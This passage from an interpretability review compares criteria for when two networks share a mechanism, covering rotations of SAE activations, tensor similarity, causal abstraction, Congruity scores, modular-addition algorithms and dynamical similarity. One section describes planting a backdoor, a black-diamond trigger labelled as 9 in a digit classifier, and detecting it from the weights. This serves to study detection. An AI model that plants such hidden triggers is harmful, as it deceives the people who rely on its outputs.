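McCann tested whether an SAE trained on the first model could reconstruct the second model's activations, using explained variance as the score, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the mean. Across nine seeds of Pythia-70m, the score without rotation was negative at most layers and as low as −2.11. After rotation it was between 0.85 and 0.99. McCann found the same pattern in small two-layer transformers trained to check whether brackets balance.

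The evidence that the rotation is random comes from its distance to the identity matrix $I$. For an orthogonal matrix in $d$ dimensions,

$$\lVert R - I \rVert_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R),$$

and the trace of a large random rotation is close to zero. With $d = 512$, the expected distance is $\sqrt{1024} = 32$, and McCann measured an average of 31.99. The eigenvalues also had the distribution that random rotations have.

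We can't tell from the orthogonal matrix alone whether two models share a mechanism. Procrustes returns such a matrix for any two sets of activations, and we would expect it to look random if the two sets were unrelated. The claim that the models share a mechanism depends on how well their activations match after the rotation.

The reconstruction scores are weak evidence because an SAE can also score well on random noise that shares only the mean and covariance of the real activations. In the bracket models, the same SAE scored 0.94 to 0.98 on such noise and 0.976 to 0.990 on the rotated activations.

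A more demanding test is whether the same features activate on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation between corresponding features rose from at most 0.08 before rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. This is a large improvement, but rotation leaves much of the difference unexplained. McCann attributes the rest to a smaller effect that isn't a rotation.

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. When SAEs were trained separately on each Pythia seed, the directions in one dictionary had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 with their closest counterparts in another. A random rotation in 512 dimensions would leave almost every direction nearly perpendicular to its original orientation, so we estimate that the closest counterparts would average below 0.2. The similarity may be high because the SAEs started from the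 same initial values, which *Aligned Training* identified as the source of another method's apparent stability.

The weights matched worse than the activations. McCann searched for the combination of head reorderings, rotations and neuron rescalings that brought the bracket models' weights closest together. The largest remaining mean squared difference in any matrix was at least 0.26, against a preset threshold of 0.001, even though the models shared fixed input and output weights, which made matching easier. The effects of ablating corresponding components also had a correlation of only 0.52 to 0.69 across aligned models, although the models' outputs were almost identical. We think the results support the claim that a rotation accounts for much of the mismatch between activations, but not the stronger claim that the models are rotated copies of one mechanism.

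Sweeney's results for separately pretrained models are consistent with this. When Sweeney tried to match their coordinates one to one, the complete map failed on new data, and only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates had stable partners. Models derived from the same pretrained base kept at least 96% of their coordinates in place, so the numbering is a good guide to which coordinates correspond only within a family.

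### Comparing functions through their weights

Aligning weights requires a search, which can miss a match that exists. An alternative is to compute a quantity from the weights that is the same for every model in an orbit. In *Curvature Meets Bispectrum*, Wang and Wang (2026) take this approach for transformers and aim to identify functionally equivalent models efficiently.

In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) propose a score called tensor similarity. They want a measure that doesn't depend on a dataset, ignores transformations that leave the function unchanged, and is fast enough to compute for large networks. They don't think ordinary networks allow all three, so they use networks that multiply signals together instead of applying the usual activation functions. Every output of such a network is a polynomial in the inputs, and a tensor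 (an array with several indices) can hold the polynomial's coefficients.

Suppose a layer computes $x_1 x_2$. It could store this as "the first input times the second" or as "the second times the first". The two tensors have their single nonzero entry in different places, so their ordinary cosine similarity is 0, even though the function is the same. Averaging each tensor over the possible orders of its inputs splits the entry equally between both places, and the similarity becomes 1. For functions $A$ and $B$, the full score is

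$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[A(x)\cdot B(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert A(x)\rVert^2 \;\mathbb{E}\lVert B(x)\rVert^2}},$$

where $x$ is random noise from a normal distribution. The averages don't require any sampling, because the researchers can calculate them exactly from the weights. The score is 1 only if one function is a positive multiple of the other.

They tested the score with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger. They trained a classifier on photographs of house numbers, then continued training after adding a small black diamond to 10% of the images and labelling those images as 9. The trigger worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary test images remained at 81%. For each measure, they took the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the change and subtracted the average between checkpoints on opposite sides. A higher result means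 the measure detected the backdoor more clearly.

| Measure | Separation before and after the backdoor |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |
| Cosine similarity of the raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole model | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, digit 9 only | 0.43 |

Comparing outputs on triggered images worked best but requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity detected the change without that knowledge, and singling out the digit 9 made the signal stronger. This is an advantage over testing behaviour on a fixed dataset, although the network had only one layer and the score can't be calculated for ordinary transformers.

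Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say their method verifies that two subnetworks "execute identical internal logic". We think this goes too far, since a score of 1 shows only that the subnetworks compute the same function up to scale. The two ways of computing XOR are an example. For inputs of 0 and 1, the gates of the first formula are the polynomials $p = a + b - ab$ and $q = ab$, and those of the second are $r = a - ab$ and $s = b - ab$. One network could output $p - q$ and another $r + s$. Both outputs equal $a + b - 2ab$ for all $a$ and $b$, so tensor similarity is exactly 1, although an intervention on $p$ has no counterpart among interventions on $r$ and $s$ alone. Scoring each intermediate quantity separately would reveal the difference, but someone would first have to choose which ones to compare.

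Scores below 1 also depend on the choice of random noise as input. Two functions could differ greatly on realistic images and only slightly on noise, or vice versa. The score therefore depends on an assumption about which inputs matter, even though it doesn't depend on a dataset.

### Equal functions on different orbits

Whether orbits can distinguish the two XOR networks depends on which symmetries we allow. Zhao and colleagues begin with the group of all reversible transformations that preserve the loss. We could similarly allow every reversible transformation that preserves the function. For any two weight settings with the same function, that group includes a transformation that swaps them and leaves all others unchanged. Any two networks with the same function and architecture would then share an orbit, so the criterion would amount to behavioural identity.

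To avoid this, we need to restrict the symmetries. Van Nierop requires a rule that one can state without knowing the weights. Reordering neurons meets this requirement, but exchanging two particular networks doesn't. The restriction is reasonable because a rule that works for every network of an architecture plausibly reflects redundancy in how the architecture describes functions. Under this restriction, the XOR networks lie on different orbits, because no change of coordinates applied to $p$ and $q$ can produce $r$.

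Restricting the symmetries also separates other networks that compute the same function, sometimes for good reason. Suppose two hidden neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. One network outputs $h_1$ and ignores $h_2$, and another produces the same output as $\tfrac12 h_1 + \tfrac12 h_2$. Reordering and rescaling can't turn one network into the other, because they never make a zero weight nonzero. Ablating $h_1$ eliminates the first network's output but only halves the second's, so a researcher interested in interventions should want to separate them.

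In other cases the separation is pointless. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a single neuron computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(ax + b)$. With $a = 0$, it outputs 0 for every input whether $b$ is 0 or −1, but rescaling can't turn one setting into the other. They call transformations between such settings hidden symmetries. Experiments they cite suggest that these are more common in deeper ReLU networks and less common in wider ones. Mathematicians have proved that some simpler networks, such as those with tanh activations under certain conditions, have none.

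Such proofs limit what structural identity can add to behavioural identity. If the known symmetries account for all the ways that an architecture can represent a function, two networks with the same function must lie on the same orbit. Knowing the orbit then adds nothing about the mechanism that the complete function doesn't already determine. By Wang and Wang's theorem, this is true of a typical attention layer considered alone, so for these layers the two criteria differ only for special weight settings. The theorem doesn't make behavioural tests sufficient in practice, because they cover only a few inputs and the theorem concerns all of them.

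### Approximate and local versions

For most questions about mechanisms, the criterion's main weakness is that it compares whole networks. If one training step slightly changes the probability of one word in one context, the network leaves its orbit, and every mechanism in it counts as different. The criterion also can't be used to say that two models share a mechanism for indirect object identification (IOI) but do arithmetic differently.

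One remedy is to compare parts of the network, such as attention heads. The products $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_O W_V$ identify a head regardless of the rest of the network, and requiring both to match exactly gives an equivalence relation between heads. But training usually changes every head a little, so exact matches would be rare even between successive checkpoints. Comparing heads across separately trained models would also require a shared coordinate system for the residual stream, which brings back the problem of choosing a rotation.

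Tensor similarity can also localise differences to a single output. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a classifier on the digits 0 to 4, added the other digits one at a time, and later removed 9 from the training data and then restored it. The score for the digit 9 grouped the stage where 9 was missing with the stages before it was introduced, and separated both from the stages where it was present. Such a score is useful for finding out what further training changed, but it compares everything that contributes to an output, so it can't be used to determine whether the same internal parts are responsible.

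Researchers can also compare networks on a restricted set of inputs. Zhao and colleagues define weaker symmetries that preserve a network's output only on a given batch of data, or preserve only its average over a distribution. Having identical outputs on a fixed batch is still an equivalence relation, so transitivity holds, but the criterion misses anything that the batch doesn't trigger, such as a backdoor.

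Allowing approximate matches is more useful and more costly. We could measure the distance between two weight settings $\theta$ and $\phi$ after the best alignment:

$$d(\theta, \phi) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \lVert g\theta - \phi \rVert.$$

If the symmetries preserve lengths, as reorderings and rotations do, this distance satisfies the triangle inequality. If networks A and C are each within 0.1 of B, they are within 0.2 of each other. Closeness isn't transitive, but the maximum possible distance grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Rescaling doesn't preserve lengths, so a researcher would first have to choose a standard scale for each head, for example by giving its query and key matrices the same norm.

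Distance between weights is still a poor measure of difference in mechanism. In McCann's bracket model, ablating two heads barely changed the output, yet their weights were about as large as those of heads that mattered. Nothing in training made such heads converge across seeds, so they contributed a substantial part of the measured difference. Conversely, a small change to an important head could alter the output considerably.

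Another approach is to follow a mechanism through many small changes. Sweeney matched coordinates between successive checkpoints and chained the matches together, testing the method on fine-tuning runs of a Qwen2.5 model where the correct matching was known. After 1,500 steps, chaining correctly matched 91.1% of coordinates across pairs of runs, compared with 60.3% for matching the final models directly. For a Llama model, chaining was 17.8 percentage points better after 200 steps but 3.4 points worse after 1,500, because a few links were wrong. Because errors accumulate, a chain of 50 links that each kept 99% of the correct matches would preserve only about 61% of them, if the errors were independent.

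Chaining restores transitivity, but the result may then depend on the path. In their work on the geometry of transformers, Wang and Wang show that this path dependence generally arises when coordinates are carried through weight space. Coordinates carried around a closed loop may come back changed, even though the network's weights are the same at the start and end. A criterion that relies on such chains could therefore match parts of a network with different parts of the same network.

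## Structural identity as a shared algorithm

Orbits are too strict for comparing separately trained networks. When researchers say that two models solve a problem in the same way, they usually mean that both implement the same algorithm. Under this looser version of structural identity, the networks can differ in weights, head counts and directions as long as they go through the same steps. To apply it, we need to know when a network implements an algorithm.

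### When a network implements an algorithm

The main account of implementation in interpretability is causal abstraction, which uses two translations. A map $\tau$ turns a state of the network (all its activations) into a state of the algorithm (the values of all its variables), and a map $\omega$ turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Let $N_I(x)$ be the state that the network reaches on input $x$ under the intervention $I$, and let $A_J(x)$ be the state that the algorithm reaches under the intervention $J$. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if

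$$\tau(N_I(x)) = A_{\omega(I)}(x)$$

for every input and every allowed intervention, including the one that changes nothing. This is a commuting condition. Intervening on the network and then translating the result has to give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the condition doesn't specify where the network represents each variable. A constructive abstraction specifies this by dividing the network's units into non-overlapping blocks. Each variable of the algorithm gets its own block and its own map from that block's activations to the variable's value. Any unused units go into a leftover block.

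For example, suppose an algorithm adds three numbers by first computing $S = a + b$ and then outputting $S + c$. A network for the same task has two hidden units, $u = a$ and $v = b$, and outputs $u + v + c$. The block for $S$ contains both units, and its map is $S = u + v$. On the input (1, 2, 4), the network outputs 7. If an experimenter sets $u$ to 5 and $v$ to 0, the network outputs 9. This intervention translates to setting $S$ to 5, which makes the algorithm output 9 too. Setting $u$ to 2 and $v$ to 3 also translates to setting $S$ to 5 and gives the same output, so the abstraction ignores how the network splits the sum between the units.

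Setting $u$ alone to 5 does not translate into an intervention on the algorithm, because $S$ would still vary with $b$. The abstraction therefore does not predict the effect of ablating one of the two units, and two networks that both implement the algorithm could respond differently to that ablation.

Suppose a second network computes $u$ and $v$ the same way but doesn't use them, and instead adds the three inputs through direct connections to the output. Its outputs are correct, and $u + v$ equals $S$ on every input. But when the experimenter sets $u$ to 5 and $v$ to 0, this network still outputs 7, so these units don't implement $S$.

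### Choosing the level first

Two networks don't necessarily share a mechanism just because some algorithm is an abstraction of both. Every network implements a trivial algorithm that goes from input to output in one step, so any two networks with the same behaviour would meet this condition.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, by Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva, proves that this problem is general. If researchers may pick whatever level of abstraction makes two models match, equivalence of interpretations reduces to equivalence of behaviour. Looking for a more detailed system that covers both models doesn't help, because one can always build a network that runs them side by side and averages their outputs, and each model is then an abstraction of that network. Sun and Toneva conclude that a comparison needs a fixed level of abstraction. Craver's argument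 about biological mechanisms leads to the same conclusion.

Sharing an algorithm is also not transitive. Méloux and colleagues found networks that several algorithms fit equally well. One such network might share algorithm A with a second network and algorithm B with a third, while the second and third share no algorithm. We can restore transitivity by fixing a list of algorithms and a set of permitted maps, and counting two networks as the same if they implement exactly the same algorithms on the list. This is an equivalence relation, but which networks count as the same depends on the list and the maps.

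### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

Writing such a list is difficult for tasks that nobody knows how to program. Sun and Toneva propose a way to compare models without one. They call an algorithm at a fixed level an interpretation, and any model that fits it an implementation. Two interpretations are equivalent if and only if they have the same implementations.

The principle reduces comparing algorithms to comparing sets of models. Sun and Toneva measure the gap between two sets by the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other. For the sets {0, 1} and {0, 1, 5} on a number line, the Hausdorff distance is 4, because 5 is 4 away from 1, the nearest member of the first set.

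Nobody can list all the implementations of an interpretation, so their algorithm, Congruity, samples them:

1. Find components of the first model that don't matter for the task, and make variants of the model by changing or ablating them. The interpretation should survive these changes, so each variant counts as another implementation.
2. Make variants of the second model in the same way.
3. Measure how well a linear map can turn the hidden activations of one variant into those of another, and vice versa.
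4. Let $p_1$ be the proportion of trials in which a variant of the first model is closer to another variant of the first model than to a variant of the second. Define $p_2$ likewise for the second model.
5. Compute the score $1 - |p_1 + p_2 - 1|$.

If the two sets of variants are indistinguishable, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are both one half and the score is 1. If variants are always closer to others in their own set, both proportions are 1 and the score is 0.

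The score can also be 1 for sets that differ. Suppose one model's variants form a tight cluster and the other's are scattered widely around it. Variants in the cluster are always closer to each other than to the scattered ones, so $p_1 = 1$. The scattered variants may all be closer to the cluster than to one another, which would make $p_2 = 0$. The sum would then be 1, as it would be for identical sets. Reporting the two proportions separately would avoid this.

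Sun and Toneva first tested the method on models with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers is a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six programs for it in RASP, a language whose programs compile into transformers. Four sort the list and then check it in different ways, for example by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates. They trained 100 transformers of varying size to implement each program, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate.

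Congruity scores were high between models of the same program. They averaged 0.43 between models of different sorting programs and 0.01 between models of sorting programs and models of duplicate-finding programs, so the score seems to reflect how similar the algorithms are. This is good evidence that Congruity can detect a difference in algorithm even when the architecture also varies. But the training method forced each model's internal states to respond to interventions as the program's do, and models trained in the ordinary way may be harder to compare.

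They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters on the IOI task. Earlier studies had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models, where it was consistent across sizes. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier work, but the families also differ in training data and architecture, which could make their activations harder to convert even if the models used the same algorithm. A clearer test would use two models from one family that solve the task differently.

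The method can also compare two tasks in one model. In GPT-2, comparing next-token prediction with naming a word's part of speech gave a score of 0.48. The score was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which Sun and Toneva had expected to depend mainly on syntax.

All these scores depend on the changes that produce the variants. Sun and Toneva say that these changes determine the level at which Congruity compares interpretations. Very mild changes would leave every variant closest to its own model, while drastic ones could make the variants of any two models hard to tell apart.

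### What the guarantees establish

Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that relate the distance between two interpretations, $d_{\text{interp}}$, to the distance between two models' representations, $d_{\text{repr}}$:

$$\frac{d_{\text{repr}} - (\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta)}{\mathrm{Lip} + 1} \;\le\; d_{\text{interp}} \;\le\; \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + 2\omega + d_{\text{repr}} + \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta.$$

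The bounds rest on these assumptions:

- The models' outputs on the task differ by less than $\Delta$.
- For each model, linear maps can convert every layer's representation into the output and back, with errors below $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$.
- A small change in a circuit changes its representation by at most $\mathrm{Lip}$ times as much.
- The representations reveal the measured parts of the circuits to within $\omega$ (here an error, not the map between interventions).
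- For the upper bound, the second interpretation has at least one implementation in the first model's architecture with a good representation.

The terms $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are the greatest distances between two implementations of the same interpretation.

Sun and Toneva describe representation similarity as necessary and sufficient for equivalence, but their bounds seem to us much weaker than that. One of their lemmas shows that $d_{\text{repr}}$ is at most $\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta$ under the same assumptions. If each model's layers can be mapped linearly to its output and back, and the two outputs nearly agree, then one model's layers can be mapped to the other's through the output. The lower bound is therefore never above zero, so it adds nothing to the fact that a distance can't be negative. The upper bound is informative only if the spreads $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are small,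 since it includes them even when the representations match perfectly.

A third result gives a lower bound on $p_1$, equal to 1 minus the sum of two probabilities that depend on a freely chosen positive number $\varepsilon$. A large enough $\varepsilon$ makes both probabilities zero, so $p_1$ would have to be 1 even for identical interpretations, where it should be one half. The proof appears to need the extra condition that the interpretations lie further apart than the spread of the first. The case for Congruity therefore depends more on the experiments than on the theorems.

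### The clock and the pizza

Networks trained on modular addition are a hard case for the idea of a shared algorithm, because researchers have studied them closely and still described them differently. The task is to compute $a + b$ modulo $n$. On a clock face, for example, $n = 12$, so 6 + 10 = 4.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned the task. It places numbers on circles of several frequencies, as Schiffman's algorithmic cores appear to do, so that $a$ has the angle $\theta_a = 2\pi f a/n$ at frequency $f$. Nanda and colleagues concluded that it adds the angles of the two inputs. The cosine of the combined angle is

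$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b,$$

so this algorithm, later called the clock, has to multiply one input's coordinates by the other's. Each possible answer $c$ then gets the score $\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c)$, which is highest when $c$ is correct.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes another algorithm that works inside the circle. The network averages the two points and uses the direction of their midpoint. On a clock face, 1 is at 30 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees, so their midpoint is at 60 degrees. Doubling this gives 120 degrees, the position of 4. For 6 and 10, the midpoint is at 240 degrees, and doubling gives 480 degrees, which is also the position of 4. Instead of multiplication, this algorithm needs an operation like absolute value, which ReLU layers compute easily.

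The midpoint moves towards the centre as the two numbers get further apart on the circle, and its direction becomes harder to read. This affects the scores, which *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives as

$$\left|\cos\frac{\theta_a - \theta_b}{2}\right| \cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c).$$

The clock's scores do not depend on the distance between $a$ and $b$ in this way. The two accounts therefore imply different scores and different MLP input activations for the same network. In the original experiments, the pizza was associated with networks that attend equally to both numbers, and the clock with networks that learn where to attend.

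### From addition to other groups

Modular addition defines a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Another group, $S_5$, consists of all the ways to reorder five objects, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. Researchers also disagreed about how networks learn these operations.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposes a single algorithm for combining two elements of any group. The algorithm uses a representation, which in mathematics assigns each element $a$ a matrix $\rho(a)$ so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. The network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. Different circuits in one network use different irreducible representations, which can't be split into smaller ones. For modular addition, the matrices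 are rotations, and this is the clock algorithm.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) recreated the experimental setup for $S_5$ and $S_6$ but concluded instead that the networks use cosets. For example, under addition modulo 6, the numbers 0 to 5 split into the cosets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}, and also into {0, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 5}. To add 4 and 3, a network could compute that the answer is in both {1, 4} and {1, 3, 5}, which leaves only 1.

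The two accounts can agree about what a single neuron computes, because a function built from a representation can also separate cosets. They disagree about how the network combines these functions, since detecting cosets doesn't require multiplying matrices. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) follows up on both papers and reports that the trained networks are equivariant in both inputs, meaning that changing an input by a group element changes the output in a corresponding way. Both sides could agree on this property, but several algorithms could have it.

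### A dispute over facts or over detail?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all the networks follow one template, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. In the exact theorem, a number's remainders for several moduli with no common factors determine its remainder for their product, as in the example of addition modulo 6. When $n$ is prime, there are no useful exact cosets, but a neuron that follows a wave of one frequency still responds to a set of similar numbers, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Networks can find the answer by combining several frequencies. McCracken and colleagues prove that a number of frequencies proportional to $\log n$ is enough to separate the answer clearly from the alternatives, and the number in trained networks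 grew at that rate.

McCracken and colleagues also checked the account by replacing neurons with fitted waves. In MLPs with up to four layers, sums of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$ could replace every neuron without lowering the 100% test accuracy. Deeper transformers also needed waves in $a + b$ after the first layer. The researchers only conjecture that the template extends to all groups, since they did not study the groups between the cyclic and permutation groups.

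At this stage they accepted that clock and pizza circuits might be very different implementations of the template, much as programs can run the same graph search with different data structures. On this view, the dispute is about how much detail to include. Someone who cares about the template will say the networks share an algorithm, while someone who cares about multiplication will say they don't, and both can be right about how each network works.

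Seven months later, an overlapping team made a factual claim instead. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the supposed clock networks had been pizza networks all along. They start from the finding that a first-layer neuron's input is close to $\cos(\theta_a + \phi_L) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi_R)$, where $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are constants for that neuron. If the two constants are equal, this becomes

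$$\cos\phi\,(\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b) - \sin\phi\,(\sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b).$$

The neurons of one frequency then depend only on the sum of the two points on the circle, which is twice the pizza's midpoint, and these sums fill a disc. If the constants are independent, the neurons together encode both points separately, and the possible states form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The clock's $\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b)$ can't arise in either case.

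Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the clock and pizza models from the original study and analysed the inputs to the neurons of one frequency. In both models, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation in these inputs, which formed the same disc. The neurons in both also responded most strongly when $a$ was close to $b$, a property that was supposed to distinguish the pizza model from the clock model. This is strong evidence against the original classification because it comes from the same models. But the analysis covers only the first MLP layer, so it doesn't show what happens in the later layers of deeper transformers.

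So the dispute over the clock and the pizza was at least partly factual. Settling it again raised the question of how much detail to compare, because an MLP that receives the two numbers side by side learns the torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the disc and the torus as one class of shapes because one can project the torus onto the disc, but causal abstraction can distinguish them. In the disc, the pairs (1, 3) and (3, 1) produce the same state, so no map can recover which number came first. In the torus, an experimenter can replace the first number without changing the second. An algorithm that still has a separate variable for the first number at this layer is therefore an abstraction of the torus network but not of the disc network. Whether this difference matters depends on the purpose of the comparison.

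### If every mapping is allowed

The gravest objection to this criterion is that the maps can do too much of the work. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, replace the rotation in distributed alignment search with an alignment map that can be any invertible function. They prove that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

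- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions whose values come from running actual inputs, which are the ones that researchers normally use.

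The argument for it is roughly as follows. After a swap, the activations combine part of one input's state with part of another's. No single input normally produces this combination, so the network's ordinary behaviour doesn't constrain where the map should send it. By the third assumption, some setting of the activations gives whatever output the algorithm requires, and an unrestricted map can send the combination there, thereby carrying out the algorithm's next step itself.

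The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption almost always holds for transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding. They acknowledge that the third can fail in theory, because a model's final layer may be unable to produce every output.

Their experiments show that gradient descent can find such maps. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the IOI task, using reversible neural networks as alignment maps. The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded which of two orders the names came in. Interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% in models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy throughout training. When the map was a rotation, accuracy rose roughly as the model got better at the task.

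If we allow every map, each network that meets the assumptions for a task implements every algorithm for that task, so any two such networks implement the same algorithms. Structural identity then becomes the same as behavioural identity, as it does when researchers are free to choose the level of abstraction. The results for random networks are a worse problem, because even models that can't do the task count as implementing the algorithm.

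### What could justify a restriction

One way to avoid the triviality result is to restrict the maps, most simply to rotations or other linear maps. Sutter and colleagues agree that linear maps do this, but they point out that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. Any such restriction therefore needs a reason beyond giving sensible answers.

One possible reason is that networks encode variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that realises a causal variable non-linearly, although some features need several dimensions. For example, a linear map can find the plane that contains the circle in modular addition, even though reading the number from its angle is non-linear. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store symbols non-linearly, so the assumption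 doesn't hold for every network. Neuroscientists also usually use linear maps between brain recordings and models, though some think these maps are too permissive and others too restrictive.

We think the network's architecture gives a better reason to restrict the map. The next layer starts by taking weighted sums of the activations, so a single later neuron can pick out a variable that lies along a direction. If a map needs eight more layers of computation to recover a variable, and the network doesn't have eight layers left, the map is computing something that the network doesn't. This suggests allowing only maps that the rest of the network could carry out, though this limit would be loose in early layers because much of the network comes after them.

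*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even simple linear maps can link causally unrelated features to imitate the variable in the researcher's hypothesis. For example, a map can make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb is singular or plural. Rotations could not recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed more expressive maps, but adding a further linear transformation made spurious pathways more likely.

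Researchers can also judge a map by how well it generalises. When Sutter and colleagues tested their non-linear maps on names that were not used in training, accuracy was low. A map that captures how the model tracks name order should work for any names, so this is good evidence that these maps had learned something else. The maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so a test that varied only the sentences would not have revealed the problem.

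Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the restriction case by case. This may work for explaining one model, but a claim that two models share an algorithm needs the same restriction for both. Suppose one network stores an intermediate result along a direction, and another stores the same result in a form that only a non-linear map can recover. If both results have the same effects on later steps, the networks will count as having different algorithms when only linear maps are allowed, but the same algorithm when more flexible maps are allowed. The difference matters to someone who wants to transfer a linear probe or a steering direction from one model to the other, but not to someone who wants to know which steps the models take.

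## Process identity during a computation and across training

Two networks can implement the same algorithm while their internal states change in different ways. Process identity compares sequences of states, so it would distinguish them. We can call it run-level identity when the sequence occurs inside a network during one computation, and persistence through training when the sequence is a mechanism's states over months of training.

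### Two ways to track parity

Suppose two systems read the bits 1, 1, 0, 1 and report whether the number of ones is odd (1) or even (0). One keeps a running parity and flips it whenever it reads a 1. The other counts the ones and checks only at the end whether the total is odd.

| | After 1 | After 1 | After 0 | After 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running parity | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Counter | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

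Both systems answer 1 and agree on all other strings, but they compute their answers by different processes. The running parity needs only two states, while the counter needs another state for each additional 1. A counter that couldn't go past 100 would therefore fail on some long strings that the running-parity system handles correctly.

Some states differ only in their labels. A third system could start at +1 and multiply its state by −1 whenever it reads a 1, which gives the states −1, +1, +1, −1. This is the running parity again, with +1 written for 0 and −1 written for 1.

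Topological conjugacy makes the distinction precise. Let $f$ be the rule that takes one system from each state to the next, and let $g$ be the rule for another system. The two are conjugate if there is an invertible map $h$ between their states, continuous in both directions, such that

$$h(f(x)) = g(h(x))$$

for every state $x$. In other words, taking a step and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling and then taking a step. For systems that read inputs, the condition has to hold for every input. In the example, $h(0) = +1$ and $h(1) = -1$. If the parity is 0 and the next bit is 1, the parity becomes 1, which we relabel as −1. If we relabel first, we start from +1, and reading the 1 again gives −1.

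Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, formalize the idea that two systems compute in the same way as conjugacy. Conjugacy is an equivalence relation, and *Analyzing Populations of Neural Networks via Dynamical Model Embedding* (2023) states that a map that matches the two systems over one step also matches them over any number of steps.

No such map relates the running parity to the counter, because on the string above $h$ would have to send parity 1 to both 1 and 3. If we saw only the first three states, 1, 0, 0 for the parity and 1, 2, 2 for the counter, we could mistake one for a relabelling of the other, so the comparison needs enough inputs to expose the difference.

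They do satisfy a weaker relation called semi-conjugacy, which allows a many-to-one map from one system to the other. If we divide each count by 2 and keep the remainder, 1, 2, 2, 3 becomes 1, 0, 0, 1, which matches the running parity at every step. *Similarity Between Two Dynamical Systems* (2023) defines both relations, along with a degree of similarity from 0 to 1 for systems that satisfy neither exactly. Semi-conjugacy can't be an identity criterion because it isn't symmetric, since we can't recover the count from the parity. But it shows that the disagreement is partly about the level of detail. Someone interested only in odd and even could say that the counter tracks the running parity and stores some extra information.

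Conjugate systems can also differ in ways that matter. Suppose one memory keeps half of its contents at each step, $f(x) = x/2$, and another keeps a quarter, $g(y) = y/4$. Let $h(x)$ be $x^2$ for $x \ge 0$ and $-x^2$ for $x < 0$. For $x \ge 0$, $h(f(x)) = x^2/4 = g(h(x))$, and the same equality holds for negative $x$, so the two memories are conjugate. But after ten steps the first retains about a thousandth of the original signal and the second about a millionth, which could determine whether a network with internal noise can still use the signal.

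### Comparing recurrent networks

Researchers who compare trained networks don't know $h$ in advance and can't try every possible map. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Geometry* (2023), replaces the search with a comparison of matrices:

1. Run both networks on the same inputs and record their hidden states.
2. Join each state to several earlier ones to make a longer vector.
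3. For each network, fit a matrix that predicts the next vector from the current one, after reducing the vectors to a fixed number of dimensions.
4. Find the rotation (possibly with a reflection) that brings the two matrices, $A_x$ and $A_y$, closest together, and report the remaining distance:

$$d(A_x, A_y) = \min_{C^\top C = I} \lVert A_x - C A_y C^{-1} \rVert_F.$$

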